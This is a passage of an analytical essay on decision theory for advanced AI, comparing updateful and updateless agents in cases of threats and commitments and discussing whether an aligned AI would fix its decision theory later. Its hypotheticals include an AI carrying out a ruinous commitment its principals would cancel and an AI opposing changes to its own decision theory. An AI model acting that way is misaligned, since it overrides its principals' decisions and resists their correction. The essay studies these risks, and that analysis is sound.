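so the AI adopts it when h is below 500. If the AI does reach that conclusion, it builds the monument anyway, knowing that it is doing up to five times as much harm as the help was worth. An updateful AI that cared just as much about doing right would refuse at that point, and the neighbour, foreseeing this, would not have helped it.

If an AI wants particular outcomes, rather than whatever is best, a moral discovery has no role in its calculation. Philosophers disagree about whether the discovery would motivate it anyway. *Internalists* hold that believing an act to be wrong necessarily brings some reluctance to do it, and *externalists* deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, if internalism is true, people might avoid learning facts that would turn them against their own interests. An updateless AI could perhaps read a moral argument, agree with it and keep following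 its policy. An internalist would have to say either that the AI felt some reluctance but its policy outweighed it, or that it hadn't really accepted the moral claim. In the discussion of Dai's list, one commenter rejects the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind, and attributes the motivation to how humans respond to the fact.

The open-minded updateless agents that Macé and colleagues describe would do a little better, because they reconsider when they discover a possibility they hadn't foreseen, and that possibility could be a moral one. But this only helps if they already cared about doing what is best.

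### What reflection could settle

Advanced AI could let people reflect far more than they can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. They expect this to clear up factual disputes and plain errors of reasoning, which account for much apparent moral disagreement, but they don't expect it to make people agree about values. More reflection could leave people further apart, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same spot may be much further apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres.

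MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect reflection to lead everyone to the same values, whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, people may come to believe them, but the truth could be so strange that few would want to act on it. If there are none, people would reflect in different ways. Some would give more weight to their first intuitions and others to simple principles, and some would let arguments move them further from their starting views.

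Their subject is values, and they mention acausal trade only in passing, among questions that may need especially deliberate effort. But much of their argument also applies to decision theory. Two people who have corrected every factual mistake about Newcomb's problem are still left with two attractive principles. One is never to leave money behind when taking it can't change what is in the boxes. The other is never to act on a policy that you would have paid to get rid of an hour earlier. No agent can satisfy both. Long reflection might show exactly what an agent loses by giving up each principle and still not show which loss is worse. The result might also depend on the order of the arguments, as in Dai's fifth alternative.

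The carry-over is incomplete. Values can vary in many ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even two utilitarians who both want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences, in which kinds of brain, contain the most of it. There are only a few main decision theories, and they agree about most choices, so reflection has less disagreement to remove. The exception is an updateless agent's prior, which can vary in at least as many ways as a system of values.

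MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. One group might turn the Milky Way into a utopia most people would recognise while another used the remaining galaxies for something stranger, and both could get nearly everything they wanted. This kind of compromise doesn't work between humans and an AI that shares all their goals. Moving money between them changes nothing that either cares about, so a human who wanted the AI to take one box couldn't pay it to do so and would need the authority to overrule it.

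### An AI that pays when its principals would refuse

Suppose humanity hands its resources to an AI that wants exactly what humans want but is updateful, while the humans would have stuck to a policy of refusing threats. Threateners arrive one after another, and each predicts with 95% accuracy whether its target will pay, demands 3% of what is left and threatens to destroy 10%. The ratio of demand to harm is the same as in the threat game, so a payer loses an average of 2.85% per threatener and a refuser loses 0.5%.

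| Threateners | Share the AI keeps by paying | Share the humans would have kept by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 75% | 95% |
| 100 | 6% | 61% |

The difference is minor with one threatener but catastrophic with a hundred, even though the AI made every payment to protect the people it serves. The table also makes paying look better than it is, because threateners would seek out an AI that pays and lose interest in one that refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this kind of loss. They think people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

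They also point out that on many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and this helps the payer. Refusers sometimes suffer the threatened harm, and payers don't. If a unit destroyed in this way counts k times as much as a unit handed over, refusing is better only when

0.5k < 2.85

that is, when k is below 5.7. If the threat were to torture people, the humans might well put k higher, and then they would want the AI to pay.

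### An AI that goes through with what its principals would cancel

Now suppose the AI is updateless and the humans are updateful. A rival could seize a region with 40% of humanity's resources, and the AI is sure the rival will do so unless deterred. The AI can commit to responding with a fight that would destroy everything humans have. Its prior gives a 5% chance that the rival would try to seize the region despite this commitment. Committing therefore loses 5% of humanity's resources on average, while not committing loses 40%, so the AI commits.

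The rival comes anyway. The humans would now cancel the commitment, give up the region and keep the other 60%. The AI fights and they lose everything. It understands what they want, but it is carrying out the policy that it judged beforehand would best serve their goals.

Humans get some protection from the AI sharing their goals. If they thought that losing everything was more than 20 times as bad as losing the region, the AI would think so too, and would never have made the commitment. Shared goals give much less protection against a bad prior. If such rivals come anyway more than 40% of the time, the commitment was a poor policy even on average, but an updateless AI would still keep to it unless its policy had allowed for learning this.

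Letting humans cancel the commitment also has a downside. A rival that could accurately predict both the AI and its principals would foresee the cancellation and take the region, so by the AI's estimate the average loss would rise from 5% to 40%. Humans might still prefer that to a 5% chance of losing everything, but an AI that shared this preference would not have committed. Humans therefore need the power to cancel mainly when they distrust the AI's prior, or when they expect to want something different once the rival has arrived. If they would lose only 1% of their resources when the deterrent failed, they could accept the risk of not intervening.

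### Could an aligned AI repair its decision theory later?

Some people think this isn't urgent. One researcher gave a more than 99% chance that things would go well with an aligned, superintelligent causal reasoner. The researcher expected it to see that threateners were reading it and rewrite itself to refuse them. If it was the first AI of its kind, it could also prevent anyone from building a rival able to threaten it. Even some critics of CDT, who object to putting a causal AI in charge of everything, accept that it could safely do one limited, important job if it thought only about things close by and couldn't freely modify itself.

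The table of threateners shows that a causal AI does nearly as well as an updateless one only if it rewrites itself before many others have studied it. After the rewrite, it still gives in to any threateners who had already read it. If 5 of the 100 threateners had, it keeps about 54% of humanity's resources, compared with 61% if it had refused from the start. If 50 had, it keeps 18%.

The AI also might not see what remains as something to repair. By its own standards, refusing a threatener who has already finished reading it would waste resources that humans need, so an AI that shares human goals could oppose changing its decision theory. An AI that defers to humans would accept the change, whatever it thought of the arguments. People who expect an aligned AI to fix its decision theory later are therefore relying on it not only to share human goals, but also to defer to humans or to want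 whatever they would conclude after reflection.

In a funding proposal on Manifund, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen argue that research on acausal interactions is urgent because the decision theory AIs end up with depends on how they develop. A causal reasoner would favour successors like itself, so more intelligence need not lead it to a better theory. They say the same is true of reasoners who use other theories, but they are more worried about causal decision theory because several pressures favour it. Most reinforcement learning with several agents rewards causal behaviour, traditional game theory assumes it, and companies might train for it on purpose because causal reasoners are easier to use as monitors of one another.

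An AI could also pass on its decision theory by influencing people. Most people know little about decision theory, and asking a language model is much easier than finding an expert. An early AI that leans towards causal decision theory could therefore shape the conclusions that humans reach, and a later AI that deferred to those humans would inherit them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen also think that acausal interactions may begin while AI systems are still poor at this kind of reasoning, and that humanity could lose all its resources if an aligned AI handles them badly.

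The proposal describes AI systems as bad at decision theory, but the most capable models now do very well on DTBench and reject CDT in their answers. That weakens the case for expecting a drift towards CDT by default. However, the proposal also suggested testing whether training a model in games against itself would change its stated opinions, and such training later moved Kimi K2.6's towards CDT. The claim that a causal reasoner preserves itself depends on an AI being able to choose its successors before humans have settled what they want, not on current models' stated opinions.

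People also disagree about whether to leave the problem to a superhuman AI. Some would have it do philosophy before anything else, so that it finds the flaws in its decision theory before others exploit them. Others reply that nobody knows which computation would correctly answer a philosophical question that people can't yet answer. An AI might avoid CDT and still go wrong more subtly, for instance by simulating a rival for so long that it gives the rival a reason to commit first.

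Acting early could also do harm. Thomas Larsen, who helped to fund the project through Manifund and thinks highly of the team, considers it somewhat likely that such research will make no progress, and is unsure whether progress would do more good than harm. If someone pushed an AI towards an updateless theory with a poor prior, it could end up destroying everything to keep a commitment, as in the case of the rival. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen say they want humans and AIs to reflect carefully before anyone locks in a decision theory. To keep that choice open, developers would have to notice when their training was already instilling a particular theory.
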